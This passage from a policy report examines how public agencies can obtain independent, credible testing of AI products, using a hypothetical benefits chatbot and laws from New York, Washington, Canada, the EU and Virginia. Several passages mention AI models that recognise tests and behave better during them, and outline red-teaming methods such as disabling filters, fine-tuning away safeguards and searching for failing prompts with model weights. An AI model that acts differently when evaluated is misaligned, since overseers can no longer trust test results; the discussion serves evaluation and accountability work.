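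Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that governments should use the sheets to start a conversation with vendors and should not base a technical evaluation on them. They suggest combining the sheets with independent audits, pilots or system tests. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that sheets are complete, and Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on the answers alone.

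These sheets were voluntary and competitors could read them, so a compulsory, confidential form might get fuller answers. The researchers scored how much vendors disclosed but did not check whether it was true. Even with a compulsory form, vendors would still be assessing their own products. The policy researcher Merve Hickok has criticised this aspect of the federal guidance of December 2025.

### An experiment with auditors' incentives

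The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants that could pollute heavily, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

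The audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

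- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

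Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from finding more honest auditors.

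Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They argue that the parts support each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report, and without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The study therefore doesn't show that a buyer would get the same results by copying only the central fund.

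Some of this carries over to AI. The false reports in Gujarat came in despite certification, limits on tenure and the threat of losing a licence, so a buyer shouldn't rely on accreditation alone. A very low price is also a warning sign, because a tester who charges for one day's work can't have marked 1,000 conversations by hand.

Other features of the experiment are harder to copy. Gujarat's auditors measured specified pollutants at specified places against a legal limit. A chatbot tester also chooses the questions, and can favour the vendor by choosing easy ones, even while reporting every result accurately. Rerunning the same prompts would not reveal this, so a second tester would have to write new prompts from the same brief. Random assignment also needs many testers. More auditors volunteered in Gujarat than the experiment could use, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is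 About to Design an AI Regulator* describes people who can test frontier models properly as the scarcest resource, increasingly concentrated in private companies.

The plants also had a reason to respond, because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. Even so, they knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their pollution controls harder on the day. An AI model that recognises a test and behaves better during it creates a similar problem, and changing how the tester is paid does not solve it. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

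The closest proposal for AI is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits. The fee scheme would be opt-in, so a company that feared a strict auditor could presumably stay out. Public buyers could discourage this by accepting reports only from auditors the clearinghouse had assigned.

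### New York's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants. Each year, they must hire an independent auditor to check the tools for racial and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that the tools are being used.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The investigators couldn't say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide whether it applies. The law covers a tool if, for example, the employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other factor, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that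 an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

Employers also have a reason not to look too closely. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer might rather risk a fine than publish evidence that someone could use against it in court.

The audits that employers did publish have serious weaknesses. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 of them, by 11 auditors. In 83%, race or sex data was missing for some applicants. The law's main measure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. By convention, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but where an audit gave the number of applicants with missing data, the researchers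 could calculate how far the ratio might move. If all of those applicants belonged to the group in question, which the researchers consider unlikely, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

A few audits could not have revealed anything about the tool. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything, though employers may have chosen not to publish failures.

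The city did not catch much of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about these tools, 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

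A public buyer can avoid null compliance more easily than a city regulator, because the benefits agency knows it is buying a chatbot and can reject a bid that lacks a report. But a statewide rule could recreate the problem if it let each agency decide which of its products count as AI. The gap between one problem and 17 is a more direct warning that an agency requiring a report also needs someone who can tell a good one from a bad one.

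### Who could test the chatbot

The agency's own staff know the benefits rules, have records of real enquiries and can keep their test questions secret from the integrator. They gain nothing from the integrator's sales. But the agency may have promised a launch date, and the manager who picked the chatbot would have to explain a failure. The temptation to be lenient grows once the agency has signed the contract, because a bad result then reflects on its own decision. Staff who handle appeals might be better testers than the buying team because they would have to deal with the chatbot's wrong answers, though they would probably need technical help.

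A government institute such as CAISI or UK AISI has specialists and public funding, but its main weakness is that it depends on developers' cooperation. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop taking part. Capacity is another limit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations, notes that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to cover, a government-run scheme could be faster than building a private market from scratch. That argument is weaker for state purchasing, where hundreds of vendors have used the GovAI FactSheet.

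Public testers can also miss problems. Raji and colleagues recall that NIST tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, until an outside audit drew attention to them. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Since July 2026, NIST has had a platform that grades models on exclusive data in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This could help an integrator choose a model, but the purchasing agency would still have to test the finished chatbot.

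Federally funded research centres are independently run organisations that work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed using them in the government's classified assessments of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency now both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The proposal names four centres that already have secure facilities and defence contracts, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

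These centres depend on their sponsor. Another proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, praises them for their alignment with government priorities and their objective analysis. The two could conflict if the sponsor badly wanted a product to pass. The state benefits agency faces a more practical obstacle, because the restriction on outside work that protects a centre's independence may also prevent the centre from taking the job.

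Accredited private assessors could take on far more work. The usual model is FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. In its traditional form, the cloud company hires an accredited assessor and a federal official makes the final decision. Assessors, like Gujarat's auditors, may therefore lose clients if they are strict. Supervision seems to reduce the problem. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which financial auditors did better work when the American audit oversight board could inspect them. Without supervision, outside assessment may do more to protect AI companies than people, which is the outcome that the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns about.

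Non-profit evaluators often have strong technical skills and a reputation to protect, and outside groups have found some of the worst failures in deployed AI. However, many need developers' permission to do their work. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their use of outside evaluators, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes that this has raised questions about the field's independence. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report could lose access next time. A legal-aid organisation, a different sort of non-profit tester, may know little about language models, but it knows how claimants lose benefits and has a strong motive to look for failures. That motive might also lead it to present a rare mistake as a common one.

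The agency could combine several of these measures. It could choose an accredited firm itself and pay a fee that it had fixed before the test. Caseworkers and a legal-aid group could write most of the questions, and a second firm could check a fifth of the topics with new ones. The contract could let the testers publish their findings after removing personal data and trade secrets. If the agency wanted the integrator to bear the cost, it could deduct the fee from the contract price. The integrator would then be unable to withhold the money or switch to a more lenient firm.

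## What access a tester needs, and laws that require vendors to give it

Even a tester chosen and paid by the agency can learn very little from a chat window that locks after fifty messages. The tender therefore has to specify what access the tester gets, as well as who the tester is. With more access, the tester can answer more questions about the chatbot, but also sees more of what the integrator and the developer want to protect.

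### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is documents, such as the developer's system card, the integrator's design notes and both companies' internal test results. A tester can learn from these what the companies intended the chatbot to do and which faults they already know about. This helps the tester decide where to look. If an internal report records trouble with shared households, for example, the tester can write fifty more questions about shared households. Documents can't show how the chatbot treats a claimant, however. The main risk to the companies is that the documents leak to competitors. The same worry made vendors hold back on the GovAI Coalition's public fact sheets.

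The next level of access is the public interface, which for the benefits chatbot is the chat window on the agency's website. Developers also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive replies. Through the chat window, a tester can check anything a claimant would see, including wrong income limits and false promises about privacy. The vendor risks little because the public already has the same access. Large tests can be slow, however. An account limited to 50 messages an hour would need 25 days, running day and night, to complete 3,000 conversations of ten messages each.

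A vendor can raise that limit for the tester. It can also switch off some of the filters, the separate checks that block dangerous questions and answers. Suppose the chatbot's model writes a dangerous answer in 2% of conversations and the filter stops 95% of those answers. Claimants would then see a dangerous answer in 0.1% of conversations, or 200 a month, and a tester working through the filter would find only that 0.1%. With the filter off, the tester would find the full 2%, and the agency would know that claimants could see 4,000 a month if the filter broke. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, similarly requests versions without safety filters or safety training to learn what a model can do if someone defeats the safeguards. The risk to the developer is that anyone who stole the tester's login could use the model without its protections.

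Configuration means the settings behind the chatbot, such as the exact model version, the integrator's instructions and the edition of the benefits manual. With these, a tester can often work out why an answer was wrong. An out-of-date manual, for example, needs a different repair from a model that misreads a correct one. Logs are records of past conversations, so they show how the chatbot responds to real claimants outside a test. But they also contain addresses and family circumstances, and a leak could put at risk the people the test should protect. Sharing the configuration could also harm the integrator, because a competitor who saw its instructions could quickly copy them.

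The Barcelona audit in *Applied and Filtered* shows what a tester can learn from records without seeing how the system is configured. The auditors had about 497,000 entries from the city's employment service, each linking a candidate to a vacancy. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, though that group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Women reached the shortlist for mid-salary jobs at 78.6% of the men's rate. But the service searched for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and neither the service nor the auditors could obtain its matching rules, the weight it gave to each factor or any fairness tests the vendor had run. The service also kept no record of who was missing from the search results. The auditors could therefore measure unequal outcomes, but they had no good way to tell how much came from the platform and how much from the staff who typed in the searches.

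Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users often see only a summary of it or nothing at all. A tester who can read the reasoning may notice when it refers to the prompt as a possible test, or when it contains a mistake that didn't affect the answer. If the chatbot correctly tells a claimant that she qualifies but has ignored her second job, it may give the next person with two jobs a wrong answer. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced an answer, so a suspicious passage is stronger evidence of a problem than a clean passage is that there isn't one. Developers hide the reasoning partly because a competitor could train its own model on it and copy some of the ability cheaply.

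Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. A tester can use it to find out whether an ability is missing or only hidden behind refusals, and how much training it takes to undo the safeguards. This would matter to the agency if the integrator planned to fine-tune the model on old call-centre transcripts, which might weaken the safeguards by accident. A developer can offer fine-tuning on its own servers without handing over the model, but the tester may still end up with a version that helps with requests the original refuses.

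With the weights, a tester can run as many trials as its computers allow, keep the same version indefinitely and study the model's internal activity. It can also calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the answer, and use that to search for a prompt that makes the model fail. A tester with only an interface has to find such prompts by trial and error. Developers guard weights closely, since they can't recall a stolen copy and the thief could train away the safeguards. The Office of Management and Budget advises federal agencies not to demand the weights. But some developers publish theirs, and if the integrator has built on one of those models, the tester can download it.

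### The argument over black-box testing

Auditors have "black-box" access if they can only send inputs and read outputs, and "white-box" access if they can also examine the model's weights and internal activity. At the start of 2024, outside audits of leading models were mostly black-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough. An auditor who only tries inputs learns which ones failed but not why, so they can't say much about the inputs nobody tried. With white-box access, an auditor can run stronger attacks, study causes more closely and fine-tune the model, so finding no faults is stronger evidence that there are none.

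They also argued for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the code, training data, documentation and internal test results. With these, auditors can examine how a company built the system and design more targeted tests. To address the worry about theft, they described technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as running the auditor's tools on the developer's machines or having the auditor work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. They concluded that an audit report must state what access the auditors had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing this. A purchasing officer can apply that rule to any report, even if the vendor gave little access.

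*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Outputs are concrete evidence about the system being audited. An auditor can test situations that haven't arisen yet, and can put the same questions to systems that work quite differently inside, which an agency comparing bids needs to do. Black-box access also carries less risk than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an auditor needs more.

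Its claim that black-box results are "guaranteed" to match the system's behaviour in real use now looks too strong. The research on models that recognise tests gives a reason to doubt it, because the guarantee holds only if the system doesn't react to signs that someone is testing it.

Most of the agency's questions about the benefits chatbot concern whether ordinary claimants get correct answers. Testers should be able to answer nearly all of these questions with the configuration, the logs and a fast interface to the finished product. Deeper access is easier to justify if the agency fears a patient attacker or if the chatbot seems to behave differently when tested. Even then, a small testing team would probably get more use from an unfiltered interface than from model weights it lacked the computers to run.

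### Permission to test

A tester can have a working login and still lack permission to use it for testing. Anyone who uses a developer's model has to accept its terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get round the safeguards, and red-teaming consists of such attempts. A tester posing as a violent man looking for his former partner would write messages that look exactly like misuse, and the developer's automated checks might suspend the account that sent them. For the benefits chatbot, that account belongs to the integrator, so in the worst case testing could cut off every claimant's access to the chatbot.

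In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers' rules against misuse also deterred honest safety researchers, who feared losing their accounts or being sued. They asked developers for two commitments, modelled on the promises that many software companies make to people who report security holes. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and would protect them from account suspension, for example by letting an independent body vet researchers in advance. A 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, added a standard form for reporting flaws and a system for passing reports to every company affected.

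Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop that also discussed testers' legal position. Rumman Chowdhury, who gave the opening talk, objected to a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Developers have since offered a few evaluators far more access than Longpre and colleagues asked for. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leading companies promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators see how they train, test and release models, much as an employee could. Apollo, itself an evaluator, welcomes this but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

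Such work usually takes place under an agreement between developer and evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the agreement cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection, including a safe harbour. Clear access rights make it harder for a developer to narrow access halfway through or stop evaluators from following up a worrying result. But nobody can foresee every kind of access an evaluation will need.

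These agreements protect only evaluators whom the developer has approved. They don't cover a legal-aid group that wants to test the benefits chatbot without the developer's approval, or the agency's own tester, who has no agreement with the developer. The integrator's permission isn't enough, because the integrator can't waive another company's terms. The agency needs the developer's written consent, specifying the accounts and the kinds of prompt testers may use.

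### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also written down the conditions they expect. AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to December 4, 2025.

SecureBio helped develop AEF-1 and has published an account of how it meets the standard's main conditions. The first is sufficient access and resources. SecureBio tests model versions as close as possible to what the public will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It discloses which configurations it had for each test, and if it thinks its access was too limited to assess something properly, it must say so in its public report. The standard also covers conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over its own analysis,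 openness about methods, and sensitive information. SecureBio's rules let a developer see a report early and mark confidential business information for removal, but the developer may not cut a result because it is unfavourable.

SecureBio considers whether the access in each evaluation was good enough to support the conclusions, rather than fixing one level of access for all evaluations. A state agency could do the same in its tender by requiring every test report to list the access the tester asked for, the access it got, and the questions it couldn't answer as a result. In its letter of September 2026, the Forum similarly calls on evaluators embedded in AI companies to disclose the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation.

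*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares the AEF-1 standard with conflict-of-interest rules in science and medicine and finds many gaps. AEF-1's checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor, which leaves out a job that ended last month or one that starts next month. In one assessment of Anthropic, the answer recorded for simultaneous employment was "No", although an evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so, although the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shareholding.

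The benefits chatbot would raise a further problem because it involves two companies, a developer and an integrator. If the "system provider" in AEF-1 means the integrator, the developer could fund the evaluator without breaking the rule on control. An agency using the checklist should apply each question to both companies.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't address evaluators' fear of losing future access. Brundage (2026) traces this pressure to developers taking part voluntarily and setting the terms. A tester who gets access through the agency's contract has less reason to worry, at least while the contract lasts.

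### Washington State's law on facial recognition

Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.050* (2020) requires this kind of access for facial recognition services that state and local agencies use.

An agency that deploys such a service "must require" the provider to make testing possible, so the duty falls first on the agency, which must then pass it on to the provider. The section sets no penalty for an agency that never asks or a provider that refuses. Because it applies to agencies that deploy a service, it gives a buyer no clear right to test a service before choosing it.

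The provider must offer "an application programming interface or other technical capability, chosen by the provider". It could choose a fast connection to the same product the agency uses, or a web page that accepts one photograph at a time. The interface has to "enable legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests", so one that was too slow to test anything would not comply. But the provider chooses first, and the tester has to object afterwards. That section of the law does not cover version numbers or settings. The General Services Administration's new federal clause also requires vendors to supply testing interfaces, so the wording of such a duty now matters beyond one state.

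The section doesn't define "legitimate", "independent" or "reasonable", or specify who may test, who pays and who resolves disputes. A provider could accept a friendly consultancy and reject a critical university lab's request as unreasonable.

Tests may cover both accuracy and "unfair performance differences" between groups, such as people of different races, ages or genders. But the provider must act only if independent testing finds material unfair differences, so a provider whose service misidentified everyone equally often would have no duty to act. If testing does find such differences, the provider has ninety days from receiving the results to develop and implement a plan to reduce them. The section doesn't require that the plan work, that the service be tested again, or that the agency stop using it in the meantime.

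For that repair, the provider must receive the test's methods and data in enough detail to reproduce it fully. This is fair to the provider, which can then check the finding and look for the cause. However, the provider could also adjust its software until those particular photographs came out right. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some of its test tasks private and withholding the answers to others. A tester in Washington could similarly hold back a second group of photographs, not used in the original finding, and check the repair with them.

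A provider need not open an interface "in a manner that would increase the risk of cyberattacks", but it is responsible for minimising these risks when it makes an interface available. The more natural reading is that the provider has to find a safe way to allow tests. A provider reading the exception literally, however, could refuse every request, because almost any new connection increases the risk slightly. A provider also need not disclose proprietary data. This exception is firmer, and would probably allow it to refuse a request for training images. The section does not require an agency to collect data or give it to the provider. That is awkward if the agency runs the test itself on its own photographs, because the provider is supposed to receive the data from any test that finds a problem.

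The section doesn't require anyone to publish results, or even to record that a test took place. Outsiders would therefore have trouble finding out how often agencies use it.

### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's federal rules cover many more kinds of system and require deeper access. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied since 2020 to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It binds departments, so it affects private companies only through contracts. The directive has become more important because Canada has no general AI law. According to *SCITUS* (2026), the last attempt to pass one failed in January 2025, and the government confirmed in June 2026 that it would rely on narrower measures.

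AGORA reproduces the April 2023 version of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*. When a department uses software under a proprietary licence, section 6.2.5 requires the senior official in charge of the programme to ensure three things.

1. All released versions of the proprietary components are "delivered to, and safeguarded by, the department". If a claimant appeals against a decision from March, an investigator can examine the software that was running in March.
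2. The government keeps the right to access and test the system, including every released version, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.
3. The government may authorise external parties to review and audit the components as part of that access.

The right to test applies only where testing is necessary for a "specific audit, investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The law firm Osler's summary of the directive mentions the right to test and bring in auditors but omits this limit, which a vendor's lawyer would certainly notice. A department could open an audit whenever it had a concern, so the limit may not be much of an obstacle, though it fits routine monthly testing less well.

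It also fits badly with the rest of the directive. Before launch, departments must have processes for testing the data and the underlying model for unintended bias. For systems with moderate or greater effects on people, outside experts must also review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. Both duties require some access, but section 6.2.5 doesn't clearly entitle the department to get it from the vendor for either purpose. A careful official would add that right to the licence separately.

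In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed making it a general duty to obtain and safeguard every software version, whatever the licence. The rights to test and to bring in outside auditors would keep their wording and move to section 6.2.6. Amendments took effect on June 24, 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes them as increasing transparency, strengthening senior officials' accountability and enhancing testing and monitoring. It doesn't mention the access clauses, so anyone who wants to copy them should take the wording and numbering from the directive now in force. Systems that departments already had were due to comply by June 24, 2026, according to *SCITUS*.

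Unlike the Washington section, the directive provides for consequences, which are whatever measures the Treasury Board considers appropriate under financial administration law. They apply to institutions and officials, so a vendor that refuses a test faces only the consequences set out in its licence. Some federal bodies are outside the directive. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers about 97 federal institutions but not the Canada Revenue Agency. A department that can't meet a requirement may apply to a central review board for an exception.

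### The benefits chatbot under both laws

Neither law applies to the state agency's chatbot, but a drafter might borrow the wording of either one. The developer hosts the model on its own servers and has signed nothing with the agency. With "chatbot" in place of "facial recognition service" in the Washington text, a tester could expect roughly this from the integrator:

| What the tester wants | Washington's wording | Canada's wording |
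|---|---|---|
| A faster or unfiltered interface | Only if the integrator chooses to offer it | Arguably, during a specific audit or investigation |
| The integrator's instructions and filters | The integrator could refuse if they count as proprietary data | Yes, as components of its software |
| Conversation logs | No mention | No mention in the access clauses |
| The model's reasoning | No mention | No mention |
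| Fine-tuning | No mention | No mention |
| The weights | No mention, and proprietary in most cases | Perhaps, if weights are "software components", but the integrator has none to deliver |

Under the Washington wording, the integrator could comply by opening the finished chatbot to testers, which is enough to check most of what claimants see. If the tester found that the chatbot gave much worse service to people writing in a second language, the drafter would first have to make sure that those people counted as a protected group. The integrator would then have ninety days, in which it could rewrite its instructions, correct the manual or move to another model, but it couldn't retrain someone else's model. Meanwhile the chatbot would handle about 600,000 conversations, and a fault that spoiled one in a thousand would spoil another 600 before the deadline. A drafter could add a duty to switch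 off the affected function until a new test showed that the repair had worked.

The Canadian wording might not cover the chatbot. Under the scope guide, the directive applies to a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not to one that directs clients to government websites. A chatbot that answers questions about eligibility falls between the two. If it wrongly tells a claimant that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, and then no official makes a decision about her. On a strict reading, the chatbot has supported no administrative decision, even though she lost the benefit because of it. A state that copied the directive should extend it to systems that advise the public about their entitlements.

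If the wording did apply, the archive would be incomplete. The integrator could deliver every version of its instructions, filters and reference documents, but the model would stay on the developer's servers. Once the developer retired that model, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Flash, an investigator could no longer rerun the conversation that misled a claimant in March, and the integrator could not honour the contractual right to test "all released versions". The agency could ask for the developer's promise to keep old versions available for a fixed period, and could store the transcripts itself in case it doesn't get one. If rerunning old versions matters enough, the agency could accept only bids built on models whose weights the integrator holds, although this would rule out models offered only through an interface.

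## When a test report can replace access to the model

An agency can avoid much of the work of negotiating access by accepting a report on tests that someone else has already run, but only if it can learn about as much from the report as from its own test.

A bidder whose report falls short can still remain eligible by opening its chatbot to the agency's tester. Comparing the report with a real test therefore shows how much testing the agency still has to do.

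### Seven checks

The agency can treat a report as equivalent evidence if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Version: did the tester use the exact model version that claimants will use?
2. Configuration: did the chatbot have the same instructions, reference documents, settings and filters?
3. Use: did the test tasks resemble what claimants will ask, including the dangerous cases?
4. Method and sample: would the test probably have caught failures at a rate the agency can't tolerate?
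5. Independence: was the tester outside the control of both the vendor and the developer?
6. Date: is the test recent enough that the benefit rules and the known methods of attack are still the same?
7. Detail: does the report contain enough for another competent tester to check the result?

The agency shouldn't score these and add up the points, because a report with six good marks still describes a different product if it covers the wrong model version.

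The version check matters because developers often sell a model under a general name that always points to the latest update, alongside dated versions that stay fixed. A report that gives only the general name fails the check, because nobody can tell which update the tester had. For the integrator's own files, the tester can print a hash in the report. This is a short string that software computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The agency can then compute the hash of the instructions in its own chatbot and see whether the two match, without either company having to publish the instructions. Someone the agency trusts has to compute this second hash, because otherwise the integrator could just repeat the one in the report.

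A report can pass the check on use for some questions and fail it for others. Suppose an independent firm tested the same chatbot for a neighbouring state. Frightened claimants write in much the same way in both states, so the results on people in danger would still apply. The results on income limits wouldn't apply if the two states set different limits. The agency could accept the report's results on people in danger and run its own test on income limits.

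The agency needs to check the date separately because a chatbot can become out of date without changing. If the legislature raises an income limit in October, a chatbot that passed in September with the old manual will start giving wrong answers, even though every file still matches the report. Attackers also learn new tricks. The agency might reasonably accept a year-old result on factual questions whose answers haven't changed, but want a much more recent one on whether a violent man can persuade the chatbot to help him.

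To be detailed enough, the report should include the prompts or a fair sample of them, the marking rules, the number of trials, the raw results and any limits on the tester's access. If an integrator objects to publishing all this, the agency can read it in confidence.

Caseworkers can then check the reported failure rate with a small test of their own. Suppose the report gives a rate of 1%. They send the chatbot 200 new questions of the same kind and mark the replies, which takes just under seven hours at two minutes each. If the 1% figure is right, they should find about two failures. They would find six or more only 1.6% of the time, so six failures would be a good reason to reject the report. If they follow this rule and the true rate is 5%, they will reject the report about 94% of the time. But if the true rate is 2%, double the reported figure, they will reject it only about one time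 in five.

### What European buyers have to accept

Public buyers in the European Union must by law consider equivalent proof. Article 44 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lets a buyer demand a test report or certificate from a conformity assessment body, an organisation officially accredited to test, inspect or certify products. A buyer that asks for certificates from one specific body must also accept those from equivalent bodies.

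Some bidders won't have a report of this kind. The buyer must then accept other appropriate proof, such as the manufacturer's technical dossier, if three conditions hold:

- The bidder had no access to the required report, or couldn't get one within the time limits.
- The bidder wasn't to blame for this.
- The alternative proves that the product meets the buyer's requirements.

Suppose a European agency were buying the benefits chatbot. An integrator might say that it knew of no accredited body that tests such chatbots, and it might well be right. It could then offer the developer's system card as its technical dossier. Article 44 makes buyers accept proof in another form if it is good enough, so the agency would have to consider the card. The agency could still reject it, because test results for the bare model can't prove that the finished chatbot explains household rules correctly.

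Two details of the article matter more for AI than for most products. A skilled evaluation group without accreditation isn't a conformity assessment body under the directive, so its report would probably have to qualify as "other appropriate means of proof". And if bids are due in four weeks but a proper test takes eight, every bidder can say it had no time to get one. A buyer who wants real test reports should announce the requirement early.

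In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the Netherlands over a tender by the province of North Holland to supply and run coffee machines (case C-368/10). The tender named two labels for the ingredients, EKO for organic products and Max Havelaar for fair trade. The court accepted that a public buyer may favour organic and fair-trade coffee, but found that the province was wrong to demand the EKO label without setting out the detailed specifications behind it. The province was also wrong to give points for both labels without listing their criteria or letting bidders prove in other ways that their products met them. The case arose under an older directive. The 2014 directive lets buyers ask for a specific label on certain conditions, but they must still accept equivalent labels.

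A buyer of AI could easily repeat the province's mistake by asking only for "a CAISI evaluation". It would be safer to write the seven checks into the tender as criteria and name particular reports only as examples of acceptable proof. The American benefits agency has no such European duty, but it would benefit from the same drafting because a new testing firm could then compete with the established ones.

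Article 44 still applies, but the European rules are under revision. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the current directives (*Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*). Ministers debated the proposal on December 3, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026), and the Council and the European Parliament still have to agree on a text. The law firm Jones Day, in *Commission proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, thinks adoption is unlikely before late 2027.

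The Commission's press release on the proposal, reprinted in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), describes linked national purchasing platforms on which companies would not have to supply the same documents repeatedly. If this covered test reports, an integrator with fifty public customers could benefit. But companies could reuse an outdated report as easily as a good one, so buyers would still need to check the version and the date.

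### Virginia's 98% rule for face recognition

Virginia had a rare law that made government use of an AI product depend on a third party's test. Until July 2026, its police could use face recognition software only if NIST had evaluated it. Developers submit their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers using photographs it controls. The tests are therefore largely independent of the developers, and NIST reports results for each version of an algorithm separately.

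The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* required algorithms used by campus police to achieve at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant NIST datasets and to show "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. Vendors had to supply new NIST results every year. A parallel section covered local police.

The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for police and prosecutors, misstates the threshold as 98% "across all demographic groups", which is stricter than the law was. Suppose one ethnic group makes up a tenth of a dataset, and the software recognises 95% of that group and 98.4% of everyone else. Its overall score is just over 98%, so it would have met the accuracy requirement. Officials would then have had to decide whether a gap of 3.4 points was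 "minimal", a word the law didn't define. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* warned that weaknesses in the bill might especially harm people of colour, and noted that a good score on a single dataset was enough.

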